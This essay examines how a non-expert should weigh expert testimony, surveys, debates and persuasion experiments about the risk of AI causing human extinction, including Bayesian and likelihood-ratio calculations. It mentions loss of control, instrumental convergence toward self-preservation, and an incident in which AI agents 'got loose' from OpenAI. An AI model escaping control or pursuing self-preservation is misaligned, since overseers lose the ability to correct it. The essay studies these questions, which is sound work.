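Suppose five AI researchers tell Ruth that they are alarmed, and each statement on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 32, and Ruth should go from 5% to 63%. If all five simply trust the same internal report, their statements count as one, and she should go no higher than about 10%. Most real cases fall in between, because an expert who checked the shared source before agreeing, and could have rejected it, adds some evidence.

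The public estimates from 2026 are probably less independent than they look. Hubinger at Anthropic says more than 10%. Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hinton has said 10% to 20% and Elon Musk up to 20%. These people have read one another for years. Paul Christiano, another prominent voice, wrote an influential AI safety paper in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Ten per cent is also a convenient round number for something that seems unlikely but far from negligible. Reassuring views overlap as well, and if twenty columnists all got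 theirs from *AI as Normal Technology*, they add little to that one essay.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally likely to judge it correctly. David Christensen's standard example, from "Epistemology of Disagreement" (2007), is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither may dismiss the other's answer merely because their own calculation differs, since that calculation is itself in doubt. Adam Elga's "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) defends a similar position, the equal weight view, on which one should give a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own.

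Thomas Kelly disagrees, arguing in "Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence" (2010) that the original evidence still counts after people learn that they disagree. If $43 is correct and the first friend added up properly, she has better grounds for her answer than the second friend has for his, even though both now have some reason for doubt. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers could outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

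Suppose Ruth finds two researchers she can't tell apart, one who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50%. On the equal weight view, they should move towards each other, and she should be somewhere between them. On Kelly's view, one of them may have been right all along, but she can't tell which, so she should be somewhere in between too. It isn't obvious where, because the ordinary average is 25.5%, while averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives about 9%.

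Kelly and Christensen would disagree if Ruth then studied the subject for a year and concluded that the researcher at 50% is right. Kelly would let her rely on her own reading of the evidence. Christensen would want a reason, independent of the disputed arguments, to give the other researcher's view less weight, such as a poor forecasting record or a habit of misquoting opponents. The same condition would apply if she had sided with the researcher at 1%.

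Elga allows an important exception. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of two worldviews suggests that AI risk is similar, in which case both camps could reasonably keep their views. The exception doesn't apply to Ruth, because she belongs to neither camp.

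### Vigilance towards motivated speakers

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people are less gullible than Reid's picture suggests. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile, so communication could last only if people had ways to guard against false information. According to the paper, listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe.

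Over dinner, Ruth could tell that her friend meant well, but meaning well did not make him competent to predict how future AI systems would behave. The engineer who spoke to her brother may have sounded so competent that nobody wondered about his motives. Checking the claims was hard for both Ruth and her brother, since they had few beliefs about AI to compare them with.

Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths have since built a rational model of vigilance. In the model, a listener works out what the speaker would choose to say, given what the speaker gains from being believed and how much the speaker cares about the listener's interests. An incentive matters less if the speaker cares a lot about the listener.

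A simplified calculation for Amir, who is still at 10%, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose honest insiders would warn of danger 60% of the time if the risk is high and 20% if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 3, which takes him to 25%. If there is an even chance that this insider would have given the warning regardless, to promote a cause or a product, the ratio drops to 1.33 and Amir should move only to 13%. But if the insider had a motive to keep quiet, and there was an even chance that they would have done so whatever they thought, a warning still has a ratio of 3. Testimony against the speaker's interest therefore keeps its full force, and the same would be true of a reassuring statement from a campaigner whose income depended on alarm.

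### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models when he announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". As Marcus granted, Coxon was well placed to know the mood inside. He gained attention, with over 110 million views by Axios' count, and perhaps a future as a campaigner. But he gave up a job at a company preparing to list its shares, and people who leave at such a time often lose shares they have not yet fully earned.

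Coxon's post is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, because someone who thought the danger was small would be very unlikely to have written it. It is much weaker evidence that he is right. Many colleagues with access to similar information stayed, but an employee who is calm about AI and stays in the job doesn't get the 110 million views that his post did. The public therefore hears from the most alarmed employee, much as Amir saw the one incident an advocate had picked out of 20 laboratories.

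Two colleagues then supported Coxon by name, which at least shows he wasn't alone. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking for himself, said that concern among AI developers' employees rises with seniority. That might be because senior people know more. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the laboratory most concerned with safety, so it may have attracted worried people early on, who have had the longest time to be promoted. Only the first explanation would make their seniority a reason to share their concern.

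Readers have better grounds to trust one of the two claims in Hubinger's post than the other. He said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He leads the team that works on alignment, so he would know if there were a plan and would have every reason to announce it. His word on this is about as reliable as testimony can be. The other claim is about the chance of extinction within ten years, which he is not in a comparable position to know. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

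Other insiders have estimated different things, so averaging their figures gives a number that nobody has vouched for. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving's 50% came without a time horizon, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, his overall estimate could be as low as 35%. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which might stop short of extinction. Christiano expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but left open how likely they are to do so.

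### Employers' interests

Some readers took Hubinger's post as marketing, because it came weeks before a share offering that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. An AI company has reasons to play up the risk, since a product that might overpower humanity will seem impressive, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals more than the company itself. When Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown that same month, EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether it was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. In a survey of 350 experts by the think tank CFR, one of the top concerns was that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

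There are also strong reasons to play the risk down. Investors, customers and regulators seldom reward a company for saying that its product may kill them, and Axios compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Governments can have similar motives. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports the Trump administration's objection that America can't pause because China won't. That argument is about what to do and would be just as good if the danger were great, so it gives a listener no reason to think the risk is smaller.

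Companies have motives both to overstate and to understate the risk, so it is hard to say what a company would have announced if its leaders thought differently. Its general statements of concern or confidence should therefore change a reader's view only a little. Statements by individual employees are easier to interpret. Nanda gave much the same figure as Hubinger while working for a company whose parent had been publicly traded for two decades, so a coming share offering can't explain both figures, though an interest shared by the whole industry still might.

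*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published by employees of several AI companies in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks for American support for tools to slow it down. It gives no probability and does not mention extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Laura Weidinger signed because she thinks a technology as transformational as electricity needs to be introduced deliberately, which is close to the comparison sceptics make. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence of how likely any of them thinks catastrophe is.

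### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys avoid one weakness of public warnings, because researchers can be heard without seeking attention. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems. They know the technology, and for many of them a slowdown would mean less money and less interesting work, so their answer goes somewhat against their interests. But academics who cannot afford to compete with the big laboratories might gain from a slowdown. Worried researchers may also be keener to fill in such a survey, in which case calmer ones would be underrepresented.

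People can also favour a slowdown without expecting catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could want a slowdown because they think 2% is too high, or because they worry about jobs, and someone who puts it at 30% could oppose a slowdown because they fear China. Ruth should therefore be careful about raising her credence because of that majority alone.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that existential threat is not what concerns them. The researchers behind Ruth's 5%, however, had to estimate the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and half of them said 5% or more. Someone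 can honestly give both answers if they think extinction has a 5% chance but worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

Those who commission surveys have interests too. Scientific American connected concern about extinction with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI alongside nuclear weapons as a threat, and criticised the survey for framing its question around extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported that survey. Its support is a reason to check the questions and who answered them, but it doesn't make the answers false.

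### Does a convert's word deserve extra weight?

People often find converts especially convincing. A former sceptic who now fears AI, or a former campaigner who no longer does, knows both sides and may have lost friends over the change. Bayesian reasoning also supports listening to them. Someone who has always put the risk at 40% may simply have started there, but someone who rose from 5% to 40% must have encountered evidence that seemed to them about 12.7 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. A listener who started out much like the convert, had none of that evidence and trusted the convert's judgement completely should multiply their own odds by the same factor.

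Adopting a convert's view takes a lot of trust. The convert may have been swayed by a good speaker, and Augenblick and Rabin found that people whose estimates move a lot on one question tend to move a lot on others. Converts are also a selected group, because a change of mind makes a better story than a year of thinking the same thing. Anyone impressed by a person who became alarmed about AI should therefore look for people who became less alarmed, and for people who saw the same evidence and didn't change their minds. The convert can still be useful as a source of evidence. If a listener can check that evidence, he should not also count the conversion as a reason to change his view.

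### Is an AI system's statement testimony?

Ruth could also ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question that human AI researchers had already answered, in the same wording. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The median among 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. When the models had to name the most likely cause, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI.

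Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than that of 241 independent witnesses. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. If Ruth's 5% came from a survey and a chatbot's 10% comes partly from the same survey, she gains little by combining them. Kauk also warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A user who has only asked chatbots would not know that some researchers say 0% and others 70%.

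On Moran's account, a chatbot's answer is not testimony, because no speaker vouches for it. Kauk notes that model outputs are not beliefs, and the companies generally warn users that answers may be wrong instead of vouching for them. On Lackey's account, a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it, as long as the statements are reliable. In one of her examples, pupils learn about evolution from a schoolteacher who teaches it accurately but privately rejects it. A chatbot might likewise pass on knowledge without having any beliefs. It can do so when it tells Ruth what a survey found, since she can look that up, but nobody has shown that its own estimate of the risk is reliable.

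One could instead treat the estimate as an instrument reading, which is evidence only if it depends on the thing measured. Some of Kauk's results hint that the models do more than copy published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the upper end of their plausible range. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates, which could reflect better reasoning about the question or just more shared training data. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published ones out of the training data. A model that still arrived at 10% would not have copied the number, but its training data could still include the same people's arguments for it.

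## What happens to an audience that hears the case for AI risk?

Researchers have asked audiences how dangerous they think AI is, before and after hearing someone make the case for AI risk. Such studies can fairly easily measure how much people's views changed, but most weren't designed carefully enough to show whether they changed for good reasons.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of the physics department then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the effect on the audience.

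Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and 89 people completed both surveys. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their answers, like Marcus Williams's 70%, therefore leave out the chance that governments step in. Ruth's 5% comes from a survey of researchers that did not include this assumption.

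The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
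|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

### What the likelihood ratio and the rise in confidence mean

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. It comes from the 35 people who changed their answers. If each was equally likely to go up or down, the probability of any particular sequence of 29 rises and 6 falls is (1/2)³⁵. The hypothesis that fits best is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up. Dividing one probability by the other gives:

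(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The figure is correct, but it only compares a lopsided split with an even one. If 29 people went up and 6 went down, the ratio would be the same whether they had weighed the arguments well or been swayed by something else. It is also the largest ratio the data allow, because the best-fitting split was chosen after the answers were counted. Averaging over all possible splits gives about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the answers moved, but not evidence about AI.

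Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with belief updating, since people seemed to come away with greater clarity instead of more uncertainty. But a skilled speaker with poor arguments would also leave listeners feeling surer. If rising confidence is about as likely after good rhetoric as after good reasons, it is not evidence for one over the other.

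The rise in confidence might even count slightly against the authors' interpretation. Confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject, by 0.8 points on average. An hour's introduction to a question that divides specialists could reasonably have left some of them less sure. The top answer on the scale was also labelled "firm, unchangeable view", and someone who has just changed their mind because of new evidence has little reason to think that more evidence couldn't change it again.

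There was no control group, so we can't tell how the answers would have changed after a talk by a sceptic, or after an hour of casual conversation. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Those who stayed may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and both roles gave him a stake in the result. The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. The rise in the average does not by itself violate conservation of expected evidence, because everyone heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected.

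### Why did newcomers move most?

The people who knew least about the arguments changed their views the most. One explanation is that they had more to learn, because most of Soares's points were new to them. The other is that they didn't know the standard replies, so they could not notice when the speaker left one out.

A further result slightly favours the second explanation. Newcomers to the topic and people already familiar with it gave similar estimates before the talk, but the newcomers gave higher ones afterwards. If the newcomers had only been catching up on what the others already knew, we would expect their estimates to end up close to the others'. However, newcomers who attend such a talk may be unusual, and the more familiar group may have been too stubborn to raise their estimates when they should have. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people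 who had found the talk eye-opening might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

The fall among the ten self-described experts comes from two people. If each of the ten had been as likely to move up as people in the next most familiar group (22%), there would still have been about a one in twelve chance that none did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterargument that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but two people are too few to support it.

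Among professionals, familiarity with AI safety concepts seems to go with more worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Of the experts who knew at least a fair amount about it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

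Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. About a tenth of the survey's respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship programme that funded it, and including them would raise both familiarity and concern in the sample. The relationship is also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts think catastrophic risks are overstated. A quiz on the best replies to the case for AI risk might equally have found that people who knew those replies were less worried.

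### Audiences that hardly moved

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk reduces scepticism, as it might if unfamiliarity were the main cause. Each expert rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will not do what people want. Another was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The baseline text was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk.

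Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. The vivid scenario drew much the same response as the baseline article. Experts did find some texts more convincing than others, and rated Russell's highest. Field thinks the results reflect settled worldviews, and that some people may have been defensive.

The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference. A short extract also gives an expert little new information, in which case not changing their mind would be the right response. Among the readers who gave reasons for resisting, one complained that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These objections could come from careful reading or from a search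 for excuses. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether the same readers object to an equally naive extrapolation in a reassuring article.

A public debate in June 2023 also produced little movement. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), LeCun and Mitchell won with a swing of 3 points. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed beforehand that there was a threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unknown how many people replied. An early count put agreement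 at 61%, and the final count put it at 64%.

The final figure is about what a debate that favoured neither side would produce. If a tenth of each camp changed its mind, the larger camp would lose 6.7% of the audience and gain 3.3%, ending at just under 64%. Scoring debates by swing therefore favours whichever side starts out less popular. A net change of 3 points could also result from many people switching in both directions, so it helps to match each person's two answers, as the Harvard survey did.

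Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought Mitchell's dismissive manner and familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology, might explain their loss. One reader disagreed in the comments and thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the better points, but had still moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said nothing the reader didn't already know and accept. That is a good reason to move towards someone whose side one finds weaker overall. People on either side can also be tempted to blame rhetoric whenever an audience moves away from their view.

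### Randomised tests of content and style

Randomly assigning people to different messages, or to none, removes some of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

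In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. The researchers found no consistent sign that it does, and people still rated the immediate harms as more likely.

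The control group makes it clear that the headlines caused the change in capability ratings, but not why. Five headlines contain hardly any argument. Readers might reasonably have taken them as weak testimony that serious people are worried, or the headlines might just have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Comparison with a control group that read nothing can't distinguish these explanations, because that group received neither the information nor the imagery.

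In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a text's style, but not its content, affects readers' views. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-sounding language made little or no difference to most of the views they measured.

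Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to existential catastrophe. The questions about safety testing asked before the reading differed from those asked after it, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the drop in faith may have come from the questions.

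Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That would be encouraging, but the alarming articles differed from the neutral ones in both, since they described dangers and also warned that time was running out. Describing software in human terms is also a fairly mild rhetorical device, especially in an article that isn't trying to persuade. A frightening story or a charismatic speaker could have a much larger effect.

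UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The date therefore had some effect, but a much smaller one than a 34-year gap might suggest. People may have been slow to react, or they may have sensibly given little weight to any single forecast.

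### Messages chosen because they work

Campaigners also test messages about AI, usually to find which ones move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, picking the most and least compelling from four at a time. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The researchers, who want public pressure for AI regulation, recommend campaigning on everyday harms because they expect this to help with extreme risks too.

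This approach may work politically, but it measures how appealing a message is, not how much it changes anyone's beliefs or how good its argument is. A parent who supports regulation because of what chatbots might do to children has a relevant reason to support it. But if the same campaign also made that parent think extinction was more likely, the change would have little to do with evidence about extinction.

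In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservatives and liberals and published the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced those warnings with the story of the AI agents that got loose from OpenAI. Most participants had not heard the story, and the firm reports that it had a sizeable persuasive effect.

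Participants changed their views more in response to a real incident than to warnings by company heads, as one would hope careful listeners would, since the incident is easier to check and depends less on the speakers' motives. But the script changed in other ways between the rounds, including an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so the incident may not explain the difference. The incident was also filtered evidence, because nobody told the participants how many AI systems had run without one.

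Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence that reassurance doesn't work, because a script can exaggerate the benefits of AI without addressing whether AI is likely to kill anyone, and because the firm was looking for a message in favour of regulation.

Reassuring messages have changed attitudes to AI in other studies. In a German experiment, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that readers trusted AI more after an article presenting it as progress than after one stressing risk. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for AI. These studies measured trust and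 support, not how likely people thought a catastrophe was, but they are a reason to doubt that only alarm can shift an audience.

### An experiment that could separate evidence from rhetoric

Suppose someone repeated the Harvard evening with recorded talks, assigned to people at random. Half the talks would argue that the risk is high, and half that it is low. On each side, some would use the best arguments its supporters can offer, and others would use arguments that both sides reject, such as counting ten reports of the same experiment as ten findings. Each script would be recorded both as a plain reading and as a polished performance with stories and jokes. A control group would hear a talk about something else, to show how much answers change when people are asked twice.

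If good arguments moved people by 10 points and bad ones by 9, most of the effect would come from something other than the quality of the arguments. If bad ones moved them by only 2, the audience would have shown discernment, meaning that good arguments moved them more than bad ones did. The gap between plain and polished versions would measure the effect of delivery. Comparing the two sides would show whether people were stricter with alarming talks or with reassuring ones.

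The experiment could also test whether listeners account for filtering. Everyone would hear about the same incident at the same AI laboratory, which the experimenters had found in two ways, by drawing a laboratory at random and by searching 20 of them. Half the audience would hear only about the random draw, and the other half only about the search. Given Amir's earlier figures, the first group should end up at 31% and the second at 11%.

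This would take about 140 people in each of the two groups compared to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, if individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group alone would be larger than the whole matched sample at Harvard. Bringing participants back a month later to hear the other side would also help. People who weigh reasons should reach roughly the same view whichever talk they heard first, while people who are swayed by speakers will tend to agree with the last one they heard.

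## Do people who disagree about AI risk converge when they argue at length?

Someone who hears a single talk has no time to raise every objection or check the speaker's sources. A longer argument between well-informed opponents might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, over four months in 2022 and over eight weeks in 2023, and both times the two sides ended nearly as far apart as they began.

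### The 2022 tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock pointed out that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are few good short-term substitutes for it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to address this problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

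In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that AI specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks from AI, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

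Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before the tournament, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If so, the tournament was a poor test of whether people converge when they argue thoroughly.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next project partly to answer such criticisms. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find or test what divides them. They described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

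The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Participants argued on a shared forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main dispute.

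| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median credence in existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median credence at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus one who corrected a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The amount of convergence depends on the scale used to measure it. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the median concerned participant's odds were still about 200 times the median sceptic's, down from about 330 times. The changes in the medians correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.75 for the concerned group and 1.2 for the sceptics, whereas Ruth's change over a single dinner would require a ratio of 12.7.

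The arguments don't account for all of this change either. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and one gave no reason. The sixth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so that person had not necessarily become less worried about humans losing control. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks, so we can't tell how much the project itself contributed.

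The project also tested the arguments for concern better than it tested the arguments for scepticism. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' arguments and spent less than half as many hours on the project.

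Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this argument out of their list. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side multiplied together the probabilities of the steps leading to the other side's outcome, as Ruth's brother did when he got his 40% down to 17%. Whether survival or extinction needs the long chain of steps depends on what one expects to happen by default.

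In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says there is no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours of debate. Nobody has tried debating for that long, so there is also little evidence that they wouldn't have.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. A good crux must be able to change someone's mind and have a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change one person's belief.

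Suppose Ruth's brother, whose credence is now 5%, gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, he will raise his credence to 15%, and if it doesn't, he will lower it to 2.5%. These numbers satisfy conservation of expected evidence, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. On average, his credence will change by 4 points, up or down.

The institute uses a logarithmic scale instead of points, because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, a credence p has an uncertainty of:

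−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The value of information is how much the answer reduces this uncertainty on average. With logarithms to base 10, the brother's uncertainty is 0.086 now and will average 0.077 once he knows the answer, so the crux's value of information is about 0.009. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove the whole 0.086, so the crux is about 10% as informative as that knowledge. That would be a good score in the project, where the median concerned participant's best crux reached 5.3% and the median sceptic's reached 9.5%.

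Value of discrimination measures how much closer together two people can expect to be once they know the answer. Suppose Ruth, at 40%, gives the same crux a 50% chance, and would go to 50% if it happens and 30% if it doesn't. She and her brother are now 35 percentage points apart. They will still be 35 points apart if the crux happens, and 27.5 points apart if it doesn't. The institute combines their two forecasts of the crux by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a one in three chance. The expected gap is then 30 points, a seventh smaller than the current one. (The institute uses logarithms here too, but points are easier to follow.) The score is negative if the answer would move people further apart.

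### What would change their minds?

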